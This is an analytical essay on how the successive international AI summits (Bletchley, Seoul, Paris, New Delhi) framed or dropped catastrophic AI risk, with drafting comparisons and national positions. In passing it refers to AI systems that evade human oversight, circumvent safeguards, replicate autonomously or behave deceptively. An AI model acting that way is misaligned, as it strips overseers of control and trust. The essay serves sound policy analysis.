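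Two days later the American vice-president made a similar case at the US embassy in London. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) accepted that AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons could endanger humanity. But she suggested that the threat is also "existential" for a pensioner who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, or a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She wanted "AI safety" to cover the "full spectrum" of risk.

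This stretches the word "existential" a long way. Losing a healthcare plan may be a disaster for one man, but unlike extinction, it can be reversed by a court or an insurer. Her better point was that these harms were already happening, so governments didn't have to guess whether they were real.

Developing countries had a different complaint. In its chair's summary of the summit, the UK government recorded a concern that they might lack the technology to build AI and still be heavily affected by it. *Ethics and Responsible AI Deployment* (Radanliev and Santos, 2023) reports that Wu, a Chinese delegate, said countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size.

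The declaration, as published by the UK government, has a passage that bears on most of these complaints:

| Complaint | Who made it | What the Bletchley signatories wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty or unfair decisions about jobs, healthcare and prison | Harris and the open letter | AI poses "significant risks" in areas of daily life including employment, health and justice |
| Bias and intrusion on privacy | Harris and the open letter | "bias mitigation, privacy and data protection needs to be addressed" |
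| Fake images and false information | Harris | Risks may come from the ability to "generate deceptive content" |
| Poorer countries cannot build their own AI | Developing countries' concerns at the summit | Policies could help them "strengthen AI capacity building" |
| Workers and affected communities had no seat | The open letter | Countries should involve "a broad range of partners as appropriate" |
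| A few companies have too much power | The open letter | Nothing |

None of these passages can be a reply to Harris or to the letter. Officials had hoped to settle the wording by 25 October, and EU member states finished voting on it on 30 October, the day the letter came out. The drafters may have been answering similar criticism that had been around for months. They may also have been restating the original British position, since they left most of the work on everyday harms to other forums.

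The critics were therefore right that the summit would do little about the harms they cared about. Whether it should have done more is harder to say. People at Bletchley told the chair that work on frontier risks did not rule out work on existing ones. Governments can generally do both, but a two-day meeting with about 150 guests has less room to. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), the engineer Lionel Tarassenko doubted that such meetings could learn much about the long term, since extrapolation is often "no better than random". But if experts cannot say how dangerous future systems will be, they also cannot promise that those systems will be safe.

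Deepak P (2024), in *AI Safety*, raised the more troubling objection that a narrow idea of safety can make ordinary injustice harder to see. Suppose a company's software rejects a job applicant for reasons that closely track her race. The company can call the software safe because it has no bugs and hasn't been hacked, and the applicant may never learn why she was rejected unless the company explains the decision. Testing frontier models for help with weapons would not catch this discrimination.

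### How Seoul widened the agenda

In Seoul the leaders widened the agenda by putting innovation and inclusivity beside safety, and they named no area of danger. Their ministers narrowed it by writing the most precise account of danger in the series. This is partly because the leaders set themes, while the ministers promised to "focus on actionable items" that would put those themes into practice, as MLex reported. That division of labour doesn't explain why they chose these themes or these dangers.

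The EU, the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore and South Korea endorsed the leaders' text. No developing country did, but the drafters may still have had poorer countries in mind when they chose the word "inclusivity", because the same set of drafts included the ministers' statement, which India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda endorsed the next day.

South Korea is a better candidate. When its government agreed to co-host, the plan was for only a "mini virtual summit", according to the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), and a Korean spokesperson spoke of safety and cooperation. But the Korean government was already promoting a broader scheme. In September 2023 it had published a Digital Bill of Rights, whose principles include fair access and innovation as well as safety. The Bletchley chair's summary also lists South Korea's "New Digital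 Order" proposal among the national initiatives mentioned at the summit.

Comparing the hosts supports the same conclusion. Britain helped to run both summits, so a goal that became prominent only at Seoul is more likely to have come from South Korea. This inference is stronger for inclusivity than for innovation, which Sunak's government liked at least as much as the Koreans did.

The UN General Assembly probably also helped widen the agenda at Seoul. On 21 March 2024 it adopted, without a vote, an American-sponsored resolution on AI for sustainable development. The resolution refers to "artificial intelligence and other digital divides" between and within countries. In May the Seoul leaders welcomed the resolution by name and used nearly the same phrase, "AI and digital divides". This wording was easier to agree on because nearly every government had already accepted it. The resolution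 doesn't mention biological weapons or AI systems that evade oversight, so it cannot explain what the ministers wrote about severe risks.

The widening had begun before the resolution. In December 2023, a month after Bletchley, ministers from the 29-member Global Partnership on AI met in New Delhi. Deepak P describes their declaration as more favourable to innovation than Bletchley's. The Seoul ministers also wrote of the "full spectrum" of AI risks, a phrase Harris had used in London. The phrase is common, but its use suggests that governments could by then at least easily endorse her view of the subject.

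### How Seoul narrowed it

The definitions of severe risk look much more British. In their introduction to Bletchley, British officials had already written of misuse "by non-state actors", and the Seoul ministers later limited their definition of the danger from chemical and biological weapons to such actors. The phrase could also have come from the UN resolution on weapons of mass destruction, but Britain, the summit's co-host, had been using it about AI since the previous autumn.

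The resemblance is even closer on loss of control. The British discussion paper said that an AI system would need both the "disposition" to reduce human control and the capabilities to succeed. It gave early signs of three relevant capabilities: manipulation, cyber offence and "autonomous replication and adaptation". In Seoul, ministers wrote of a "capability or propensity" to evade oversight, and their examples included manipulation and, word for word, autonomous replication and adaptation.

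The British paper required both disposition and capability, while the ministers treated either as enough. They also replaced cyber offence on the list with the circumvention of safeguards. British influence explains much of what the ministers wrote, but it makes their silence on cyberattack more puzzling, because British officials had named it repeatedly.

This evidence shows that the ministers did not have to invent their categories in the two weeks before the summit, but it doesn't prove that a British official drafted the text. Safety researchers already used the phrase about replication, and any delegation could have taken it from them. The ministers also inherited the idea of thresholds from Bletchley, where some participants had suggested that a model reaching certain "capability thresholds" should have to be proven safe before release. Those participants had agreed to return to the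 more ambitious ideas in Korea and France. The Seoul ministers adopted the thresholds but not the presumption that a model reaching them is dangerous until proven safe.

The main rival explanation is that the ministers drew on the safety frameworks Anthropic and OpenAI already had. Ritchie and colleagues say the companies' commitments in Seoul drew on frameworks like these. OpenAI's framework scored a model's risk separately before and after mitigations, which is close to the ministers' idea of judging severe risks "without appropriate mitigations". But if the ministers had simply copied OpenAI's categories, their severe risks would have included cybersecurity and nuclear weapons. The frameworks probably influenced how the ministers thought about measuring danger more than which dangers they chose.

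The interim scientific report is a weaker explanation for Seoul's agenda than its prominence suggests. Governments at Bletchley had welcomed a report on the science of AI safety, led by Yoshua Bengio, and the interim version came out on 17 May 2024. By then, drafts of the ministers' statement had been circulating for nine days. The report could still have influenced the statement, because an advisory panel with representatives from the participating countries may have passed on its contents earlier.

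The bigger problem is that Bengio's team discussed cyberattack and disinformation as well as biological weapons and loss of control, so their report cannot explain why the ministers kept only the last two. The team also found broad agreement that existing systems were not capable of escaping human control. If the ministers had been following the report closely, they might have said less about that danger. They may have taken some caution from it, since they asked for more evidence in the same passage where they raised the danger.

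### China's missing signature

MLex reported that Chinese representatives attended the ministers' meetings in Seoul on 22 May but that China was not part of the agreements. The Chinese company Zhipu AI had signed the companies' commitments the day before. Ritchie and colleagues add that China did not rule out taking part in later summits.

Neither China nor the co-hosts seem to have given a public reason. China may have objected to the substance, but that doesn't fit its own statements very well. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, launched in October 2023, called for AI to remain under human control and for cooperation against misuse by terrorists, which covers much of what the ministers wrote about severe risk. American and Chinese officials had also met in Geneva on 14 May to discuss the risks of AI.

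The setting is a more plausible reason that China did not sign. The ministers were taking up the themes of a declaration in which the G7 countries and a few partners, without China, had promised to promote "democratic values". A Chinese minister who signed the ministers' statement would have seemed to accept that declaration too. The rushed timetable may also have contributed. Ireland is missing from the ministers' list although the EU endorsed the statement on behalf of its members, so a country's absence does not necessarily mean that it objected.

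Whatever the reason for China's absence, it could have made exact wording easier. The size of the group cannot explain the exact wording, because the ministers' group had only one country fewer than Bletchley's, and the smallest group, the ten leaders and the EU, produced the vaguest text.

A stronger objection is that almost the same governments agreed to both texts. Of the 27 countries that endorsed the ministers' statement in Seoul, 25 had signed at Bletchley. The November text said "biotechnology", while the May text defined meaningful help with chemical and biological weapons. On this view, the difference came from the preparation behind each text, not from who signed it.

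The overlap is not quite decisive, because when everyone has to agree, one government can block a sentence that 25 others would sign. But the leaked draft makes it unlikely that China blocked stronger wording on weapons. In mid-October, two weeks before the summit, Britain was proposing only "biotechnology", so China had no more specific term to remove, unless British officials had already softened the text to secure China's signature.

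The draft warned about loss of control more sharply than the final text did, so someone may well have objected to that passage. If it was China, its absence from Seoul would help explain how ministers there could write so plainly about AI systems that evade human oversight. But China had publicly called for human control of AI in the same month as the draft, so it would be strange for it to insist on removing a warning about losing that control.

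## Why Paris turned to opportunity and inclusion

France had settled on the direction of the Paris summit by July 2024, more than three months before Donald Trump won the US election. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the model that shook Silicon Valley later still, in January 2025. The Paris signatories named few dangers, and either event may have made France more comfortable with that direction, but neither led France to choose it.

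Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy for AI and the summit's chief organiser, told the Washington AI Network (2024) on 19 July that the word "safety" had "a tendency to focus on the risks", which kept people from "being on the front foot". France had chosen the name "AI Action Summit" partly for this reason, and partly to show that governments were not "just meeting to meet" after two earlier summits. She wanted to "take stock" of companies' existing voluntary commitments but not to seek new ones.

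She also doubted that the public cared about the subjects of the earlier summits, such as frontier models and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. She preferred to discuss how AI could detect cancer or change education. Her main goal was "public interest AI", meaning help with computing power, data and training for countries without much of an AI industry. So opportunity and inclusion were on the agenda almost seven months before the summit.

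### The French case for changing the subject

Much of the plan came from a commission that Bouverot had chaired with the economist Philippe Aghion. It gave Macron 25 recommendations on 13 March 2024, according to SCAI's *Report proposed by the government's AI commission* (2024). *Our AI* (2024), the Artificial Intelligence Commission's English summary, rejected the "horror scenarios put forward by some" and stated that "today's AI systems will not lead to the end of humanity". The people who worried about extinction were mostly worried about later systems, which this claim does not cover.

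The members accepted that AI created new openings for cyberattacks and disinformation, but they were more alarmed about the economy. By their figures, investment in AI was 20 times greater in the United States than in France, and they thought France and Europe risked "rapid economic decline" if the American lead continued.

*France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (Pouget, 2024) explains how this economic worry affected the commission's view of catastrophe. Warnings about frontier AI lead governments to regulate it. Large American companies can afford to comply with the rules, but newer competitors may not, so such warnings can end up protecting the companies that already dominate. The commission suspected Washington of using the risks this way. For instance, it objected to an American requirement that providers of computing power report foreigners who train powerful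 models, which it saw as an attempt to slow foreign development. France had also almost caused the EU's AI Act to fail by trying to weaken its restrictions on powerful models.

The commission had a point about costs. A month of safety tests is a much heavier expense for a company with 50 employees than for Google. This matters for how the rules are designed, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real. Clinical trials also favour large drug companies, but that does not make untested drugs safe. Governments could have limited the strictest rules to models that cross a threshold of danger, which would have spared most small developers. At the Seoul summit, France had agreed to work on such thresholds.

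French priorities are a strong explanation for the general direction of the Paris text, but they don't explain all of it. The commission had recommended three international schemes:

- A World AI Organization would set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them.
- An international fund would spend €500 million a year on AI in the public interest.
- Everyone who invested in computing power would offer 1% of it to developing countries.

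Only the fund clearly carried over into the Paris statement, as the public-interest platform. The statement omits the two schemes that would have imposed obligations. France may have dropped them because other governments would never have agreed, but no public record gives the reason.

The summit's structure did leave room for safety. Its five themes were public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. According to Akin's *France Hosts Third International AI Summit*, the trust theme was meant to build on "an objective scientific consensus on safety and security issues". The organisers also promised in *Five key work tracks*, part of their press kit, that "no subject will be avoided", and gave model safety as an example.

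The Paris signatories gave safety only three sentences. Adding four other themes cannot be the whole reason, because they could have given safety a fifth of their text and named several dangers there. They also had a good summary of the science available in the first full International AI Safety Report, which governments had asked for at Bletchley and which came out shortly before the summit, but they did not mention it.

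### Three versions of the text

The drafting record shows that those three sentences were in place early. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence for People* (2025) records that the European Commission presented drafts to national officials on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025. On 4 February the Commission gave them what it called the final version, revised to reflect their comments. Meanwhile, several people had leaked a draft from 30 January, which Transformer's *Leaked* printed in full. Readers can compare this draft with the copy that the Council circulated on 7 February and with the final text, as Digital Watch gives it.

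| Passage | Leaked draft, 30 January | EU copy, 7 February | Final text, 11 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety | Same as the final text | Same as the final text | Three sentences, with information integrity as the only named risk |
| Number of countries taking part | "XX" | "XX" | "over 100" |
| AI governance in other forums | "take notes of efforts and discussions" | "worked towards a mapping" | "take notes of efforts and discussions" |
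| Founders of the public-interest platform | Unnamed | Unnamed | Nine countries |
| "Multistakeholder dialogues" | No footnote | No footnote | Footnote citing the World Summit on the Information Society |
| Limit to civil uses of AI | Missing from the published copy | In a footnote | In a footnote |

The paragraph on trust and safety is the same in all three versions, so France had settled its wording at least twelve days before US Vice-President JD Vance spoke in Paris on 11 February.

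The "mapping" in the sentence on other forums appears only in the middle version. EU governments may have asked for it and it was then removed because others objected, or the Council may have circulated a copy with older wording. The late footnote about the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process on internet governance, suggests that at least one participant cared a good deal about what "multistakeholder" meant. The limit to civil uses may not be new, since Transformer printed the draft without footnotes. None of the revisions after 30 January added or removed a danger.

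The drafts of 14 and 21 January do not seem to be public. The first would help a lot in judging whether the Trump administration, which took office on 20 January, influenced the paragraph. If the paragraph already had its final wording on 14 January, the administration could have influenced it only indirectly, through French guesses about what Washington would accept. American pressure would look much more likely if the first draft named biological weapons and loss of control and the drafters dropped them within two weeks.

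### Vance's speech and the American refusal

Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. His four main points, according to Roll Call's transcript, *Remarks* (2025), were that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", that excessive regulation could kill the industry, that AI must be free of ideological bias, and that it should create jobs for American workers. He also criticised the EU's rules on online content and data protection at some length. The Spectator's *Read* quoted his best-known line, that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

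R Street's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* credits Vance's speech with resetting the international debate on AI policy. The speech may have influenced later debates that way, but it cannot have changed a text that was already finished. Vance did not claim to have started the shift. He said he was glad to see a "deregulatory flavor" in many of the conversations at the conference, which suggests that the mood already suited him when he arrived.

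American diplomats could still have influenced the text in private. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, gives the most specific account in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI. He cites a report in The Times that the United States had insisted that the statement not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations.

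This account is second-hand, but the signed text indicates how much such a demand could have achieved. The signatories cited UN resolutions, promised to start a UN dialogue on AI and promoted an international discussion of "AI and environment". Of the three subjects, only existential risk is missing, and the French commission had dismissed it ten months before Trump took office. If the Americans did make these three demands, France refused the two about the UN and the environment, and gave up nothing by accepting the one about existential risk.

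The United States never explained its refusal to sign, according to the Law Gazette. The most likely reason, given in the newspaper report *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*, is that the Trump administration disliked the language about "inclusive and sustainable" AI and had pushed for its removal. Both words were in the leaked draft's title and stayed in the final one, so France again did not give way. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* adds that Washington reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and diversity.

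The US administration may also have objected to the signatories' promise to address risks to information integrity, the only risks they named. Vance complained in his speech about governments policing "so-called misinformation", and an administration with that view had reason to distrust such a promise.

### Britain's different reasons

The British government refused to sign on the same day. It agreed with much of the text, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, but wanted more "practical clarity on global governance" and thought the text did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". The Americans apparently wanted less about international institutions, while the British wanted the passage on them to be more exact. Washington objected to the word "sustainable", but Britain signed a separate agreement on sustainability at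 the summit, along with one on cybersecurity.

The British explanation deserves to be taken seriously. The Paris text does not mention national security. Britain had helped to run the two summits with the strongest language on dangerous AI, and its ministers still used such language. Ó hÉigeartaigh quotes Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, as saying that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". Pouget had warned France in July 2024 that going back on earlier agreements would antagonise its allies.

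But weak wording is an odd reason to reject a non-binding text, because signing it would not have stopped Britain from doing more. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was hard to "pinpoint what exactly" the government disagreed with. Dawn reported that Downing Street did not say which parts it could not accept. Another newspaper report, *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, cites someone close to the British government who suggested that the wording was "too restrictive". This is hard to reconcile with the official complaint that the text was too vague about governance, since a vague text can hardly restrict anyone.

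British officials denied that Britain was following the United States in declining to sign. "This isn't about the US," a spokesperson said, according to BusinessCloud, and eWeek's *4 Crucial Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit* reports a similar denial from a minister, Alex Norris. But before the decision, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK's AI Safety Institute, had told Transformer that Britain should "strongly consider also declining" if the Americans did not sign.

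Britain's decision a year later casts doubt on its stated reasons for rejecting the Paris text. In New Delhi it signed a declaration that names no danger and refers to security only vaguely. If it rejected the Paris text for neglecting national security, it should have rejected that one too. Britain and the United States also made the same choice as each other at all four summits.

Four summits are too few to prove that Britain was copying the United States, particularly as neither country had much reason to refuse to sign at Bletchley or Seoul. British officials may also have decided by 2026 that refusing to sign in Paris had achieved nothing. The most likely explanation is that their complaints about the Paris text were sincere but would not have been enough on their own to make Britain refuse. Once the United States had decided not to sign, it was much easier for Britain to do the same,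 and signing would have been more awkward.

### Competition for investment, and DeepSeek

Several analysts thought economic rivalry had pushed safety aside. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) described a new emphasis on competition and growth. EPC's *The Paris Summit* blamed the shift on the race between the United States and China. Hersey's *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind* (2025) argued that national competition had replaced protection against global risks as the focus of the summits.

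The announcements in Paris support this view. Macron presented commitments to invest €109 billion in AI in France. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced a €200 billion initiative, of which CSIS attributes €150 billion to companies and investors and €50 billion to the Commission. French organisers hoped the summit would boost investment in European AI, according to the Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025). Macron also used his speech to advertise French electricity, much of it nuclear, and Euronews (2025) reported that he changed Trump's slogan about drilling for oil to "plug, baby, plug".

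Competition for AI investment gave France a reason to keep quiet about the dangers. It is hard to ask investors to build data centres in your country one day and warn the next that the systems inside them could help someone kill thousands of people. But France could have done both, as Sunak had wanted AI investment too and still put the dangers first.

Pouget's analysis suggests that rivalry could also help explain the turn to inclusion, even though giving poorer countries computing power is not an obvious way to win a race. Many governments worry most about missing the benefits of AI, so a country that offers them open models and technical help can win allies against the dominant American companies. The French company Mistral, which released open models, stood to gain from this. Pouget thought France would need to convince others that it was doing more than protecting its own companies.

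DeepSeek's effect on the summit is easy to exaggerate. Its R1 model, released on 20 January 2025, performed about as well as some leading American models, apparently at a much lower cost. Thred's *UK and US fail to sign international AI declaration* notes that the release came only weeks before the summit. But French officials had chosen the summit's themes the previous summer, and EU officials were discussing a draft of the statement six days before the release. No public record of the drafting connects the model to any change in the statement's wording.

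It is unclear whether DeepSeek gave the drafters more reason to stress opportunity or risk. It gave European governments hope that a late starter could catch up cheaply, which favoured talk of opportunity. It also meant that anyone could download a powerful model and remove its safeguards, which was a reason to say more about misuse. Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that China's progress made cooperation on security more important.

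European doubts about regulation were older and probably mattered more. France had fought over the AI Act in 2023, and the French commission blamed part of Europe's weakness on "late regulation" and bureaucracy. But French officials still wanted some rules. In July 2024 Bouverot defended EU-wide rules because companies would otherwise have to adapt to different ones in every country. According to DW, Macron used his closing address to favour cutting red tape but said AI still needed regulation to earn people's trust. *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* reports that soon after the summit the European Commission withdrew a proposed law that would have made it easier to sue companies for harm from AI. The withdrawal came too late to explain the Paris text, but it was also a move towards lighter regulation.

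### A longer guest list

The text may have been weak simply because so many governments had to accept it. CSIS reports that more than 1,000 participants came from over 100 countries, which made consensus much harder to reach. Jessica Galissaire, an expert quoted by Euronews, said that when this many countries draft a text together, the search for a common denominator often produces "a very weak statement, or even platitudes".

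The list of the 57 countries that signed makes this less convincing:

| Earlier involvement | Countries on the Paris list |
|---|---|
| Had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration themselves | 23, including New Zealand, which joined late |
| Had not endorsed it themselves, but belonged to the EU, which had | 21 |
| Had endorsed the ministers' statement in Seoul | 1 (Mexico) |
| New to the series | 12 |

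The twelve newcomers were Armenia, Djibouti, Kazakhstan, Monaco, Morocco, Norway, Senegal, Serbia, South Africa, Thailand, Uruguay and the Vatican. One of them may have objected to naming biological weapons, but nothing suggests it. The other 45 had accepted stronger language at an earlier summit, either directly or through the EU. The drafters also had to think about governments that did not end up signing, including the United States.

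The text was also less bland than a search for the common denominator should have made it. The signatories endorsed gender equality and wanted to avoid market concentration, two aims that some governments dislike, and they supported an observatory for AI's energy use. France was evidently willing to defend contentious wording when it cared about the subject.

India's role as co-chair explains the Paris summit's focus on inclusion better than it explains why dangers were left out. India wanted wider access to AI and later made this the centre of its own summit. But the French commission had already proposed both the public-interest fund and the 1% scheme in March 2024. When Bouverot described her plans that July, she mentioned India only as one of several countries whose representatives she had just met. India probably strengthened a theme that France had already chosen.

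Other developing countries may have influenced the choice earlier. Bouverot said that people everywhere she went told her they wanted to take part in AI, and that the message was "very loud and clear". The organisers then gave many of them a role. An official French text reproduced by IEU Monitoring (2025) describes a steering committee with members from some 40 countries and international institutions, and five working groups responsible for preparing the summit's results. More than 700 people had joined these groups since the summer of 2024. Such a process would naturally produce a text about many subjects, but that doesn't explain why the text left out catastrophe.

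### The complaint that Paris neglected safety

Criticism began before the summit opened. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, told Transformer that the leaked draft was "a wasted opportunity" and contained no action on the risks. Bradley said it contained "effectively nothing except for platitudes", with nothing concrete about technical research or government testing. CSIS reported that the Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign.

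Ó hÉigeartaigh thought discussion of risk had been "not so much deprioritised as excised". He reports that participants had to hold sessions on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around Paris, and that the organisers relegated the International AI Safety Report to a back room. According to CSIS, participants at the side events had lively discussions about loss of human control, while companies that had published safety frameworks used the main stage to promote new products. The companies therefore share some responsibility for how little the main summit discussed risk.

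Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". His complaint was partly about safety, but he also wanted democracies to stay in control of AI and governments to prepare for economic disruption. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would benefit commercially if democracies stayed in control, but that doesn't make his other concerns wrong.

The organisers replied that they had not abandoned safety. In French Tech Journal's *Special Envoy*, Bouverot said "we need to do everything we can to mitigate the risks" while also helping AI to develop well. But Transformer reports that she dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for them.

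Her claim about evidence was too strong even then, because Transformer could already cite growing experimental evidence that AI systems could behave deceptively. The claim also could not justify leaving out cyberattacks, which her own commission had listed among the dangers of AI.

Her other argument, that governments should move from promises to action, was better, but it should have led to more work on safety. Governments could have checked which companies had kept their Seoul commitments, or finished setting the thresholds that ministers had promised.

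The summit also had defenders outside the French government. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the move away from "AI safety" rhetoric about existential threats in *The Paris AI Summit*, although they too called the summit a missed opportunity. An article from eTrade for all argued that the summit had brought clarity to the debate and ended Bletchley's focus on risk. Fei-Fei Li, a pioneer of machine learning, praised Vance's speech as the most forceful she had heard from a political leader on AI's opportunities.

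Some people who cared about catastrophic risk concluded that the summits were no longer the right place to deal with it. Ó hÉigeartaigh advised against trying to restore Bletchley's goals at the next summit in India, because mixing extreme risks with inclusion and economic growth would weaken the work on all of them. He wanted a separate process with fewer countries and more technical experts. Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for the summits to stop.

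## Why New Delhi named no catastrophic risk

India planned its summit around the use of AI in poorer countries, so its declaration was unlikely to warn of catastrophe. The text does not even contain the words "risk" or "safety", which is harder to explain because Indian officials used both. The drafters most likely left them out because they wanted the United States to sign, but no public record shows who asked for which changes.

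### Seven pillars and a paragraph on security

India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers of the declaration. An earlier copy from the Embassy of India, Belgrade, lists 89, without Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala. The declaration has a section for each of the summit's seven "chakras", or pillars, and each section mentions at least one scheme or document that came out of the preparations.

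| Pillar | What the signatories favour | Scheme or document | Their verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI Resources | Affordable access to AI for every country | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | "take note of" |
| Economic Growth and Social Good | Wide adoption of AI | Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of successful uses | "take note of" |
| Secure and Trusted AI | Security as a basis for trust | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of technical tools, with a guidance note | "recognize" |
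| Science | Better access to research infrastructure | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | "take note of" |
| Access for Social Empowerment | Access to knowledge and services | A platform for exchanging experience | "take note of" |
| Human Capital | Training and AI literacy | Principles for reskilling and a workforce playbook | "take note of" |
| Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency | AI that uses less energy | Guiding principles and an infrastructure playbook | "recognize" for the principles, "take note of" for the playbook |

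The New Delhi text does not contain the words "risk", "safety", "harm" or "danger". It uses "voluntary" ten times and "non-binding" three times. References to AI safety had already declined at the earlier summits. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) counted 15 in the Bletchley Declaration, 14 in the Seoul leaders' text and six in the Paris statement.

Taking note of a document commits a government to almost nothing. Diplomats use the phrase to acknowledge a document without approving or rejecting it, and the UN General Assembly confirmed in 2001 that it uses the phrase this way. For example, Singh and colleagues report that 25 countries and organisations endorsed the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, so at least 67 of the declaration's 92 endorsers took note of the Charter without joining it.

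"Recognize" expresses slightly more support. But the signatories recognised "the development of" the Trusted AI Commons, which means they agreed only that somebody was building it. They came closest to a promise on energy, where they recognised that voluntary principles "would guide us" towards efficient systems.

In the first of three sentences on security, the signatories call secure, trustworthy and robust AI "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits". The purpose of security here is to make people willing to use AI. That is sensible, since a hospital won't buy a diagnostic system that its doctors distrust, but people can also trust a dangerous product. The doctors' confidence wouldn't show whether the model behind the system could help someone make a nerve agent.

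In the second sentence, the signatories note that it "remains important" to understand "the potential security aspects" better, but they don't specify what those aspects are or who should study them. They then recognise the importance of security in AI systems, industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks". Only the frameworks leave room for law, and the signatories want them to "enable innovation while promoting the public interest". The passage is more about protecting AI systems than about stopping attacks that use them.

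The third sentence is about the Trusted AI Commons. The signatories describe no dangerous capability or kind of attacker in the passage, and they set no deadline.

### What India wanted

India organised the summit around one "mantra", impact, and three "sutras", or themes: people, planet and progress. The declaration mentions the three sutras but does not name them. Singh and colleagues at the think tank Carnegie India describe the aim as a move away from building the most capable models towards using AI in farming, healthcare, education and government.

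Indian officials wanted their summit to build on the earlier ones. In the Stimson Center's *Democratizing AI*, a speaker for the hosts said before the summit that the British, Korean and French meetings "laid really important groundwork" on safety, ethics and joint action. India now wanted to move "from commitments to outcomes". By outcomes it meant AI systems that benefit large numbers of people, rather than checks on whether companies and governments had kept the promises they made in Seoul.

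This agenda appealed to many other governments. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) attributes the turn away from safety to a widespread wish to share in AI and a fear of being excluded by cost, regulation or systems that don't suit local needs. For example, a health minister whose clinics have too few doctors may reasonably worry more about not getting AI tools than about AI escaping human control.

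India's priorities are a good explanation for why New Delhi named no catastrophic risk. India chose the summit's seven pillars before governments negotiated the final wording, and none of the pillars was about extreme risks. The closest was the pillar on trust, which an Atlantic Council article published before the summit still called "Safe and Trusted AI". According to Singh and colleagues, even under that name its working group was mainly concerned with transparency, reliability and public trust. So even if the negotiations had not changed India's text, it would probably still have left out biological weapons.

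It would probably have contained the word "safe", though. In the declaration, that pillar became "Secure and Trusted AI". The working group's proposed "AI Safety Commons" also became the Trusted AI Commons during the negotiations.

Indian ministers used the missing words themselves. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the technology minister, spoke of finding "collective solutions for mitigating risks" and of putting "human safety and dignity at the heart of AI", according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*. The government was also acting on at least one harm, deepfakes. On 10 February 2026 it announced rules that require companies to take some content down within three hours, according to DGA Group. The draft declaration that EU officials received the same day did not mention deepfakes.

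The declaration also contains neither "inclusion" nor "inclusivity", and this omission is even harder to attribute to India. The pillar that Singh and colleagues call "inclusion" became "Access for Social Empowerment". Yet inclusivity was a central theme of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speech, and *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026) describes government posters across Delhi declaring that "For India, AI stands for ALL INCLUSIVE". India is unlikely to have dropped its own slogan from the declaration unless someone else disliked it.

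### Terms the United States could accept

Michael Kratsios, head of the American delegation and director of the White House science and technology office, set out the delegation's position on Friday 20 February: "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He was pleased that the summits had moved from safety to action and then to impact, but suspected that the change was mostly "cosmetic". He complained that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance and similar forums maintained "a general atmosphere of fear".

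Kratsios also called climate and equity "ideological, risk-focused obsessions" that become excuses for bureaucracy. He argued that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy.

The French commission had made the same argument about established companies in 2024, and it still doesn't show that the risks are speculative. Kratsios also compared AI with nuclear power, which he thought the world had abandoned out of fear. But the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did much to create that fear, so anyone who wants people to accept a new technology has a strong interest in preventing its first disaster.

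He wanted AI governance to be "local" because people's needs differ. That makes sense for software that screens job applicants in one country, but much less for a model that helps someone create a contagious disease, because the people who fall ill may live in countries whose governments had no say over the model.

The speech cannot have changed the declaration, because its wording had been settled at least ten days earlier. But Kratsios said that his government had stated its position "many times", and the drafters also knew that the United States had refused to sign in Paris. Many of the words and subjects in the Paris text that Washington disliked, or reportedly disliked, were gone from the New Delhi text a year later.

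| Subject | Paris, which the United States did not sign | New Delhi, which it signed |
|---|---|---|
| "Inclusive" | In the title | Absent |
| "Sustainable" | In the title | Absent |
| United Nations | Cited, with a promise to start a UN dialogue | Absent |
| The environment | An international discussion of "AI and environment" | AI's demands on energy and natural resources, without the word "environment" |
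| Information integrity | The only risk named | Absent |
| AI safety | Part of a three-sentence paragraph | Absent |
| Existential risk | Absent | Absent |

"Governance" and "regulation" do not appear in the New Delhi text either, while the signatories twice promised respect for national sovereignty or national laws.

This is fairly strong evidence that somebody wrote the text with Washington in mind. It doesn't show that American diplomats dictated it, since Indian officials could have made the changes themselves after studying what went wrong in Paris. India's own priorities might also explain some of the changes, such as the smaller role for information integrity, but they are unlikely to explain why the word "inclusive" was dropped.

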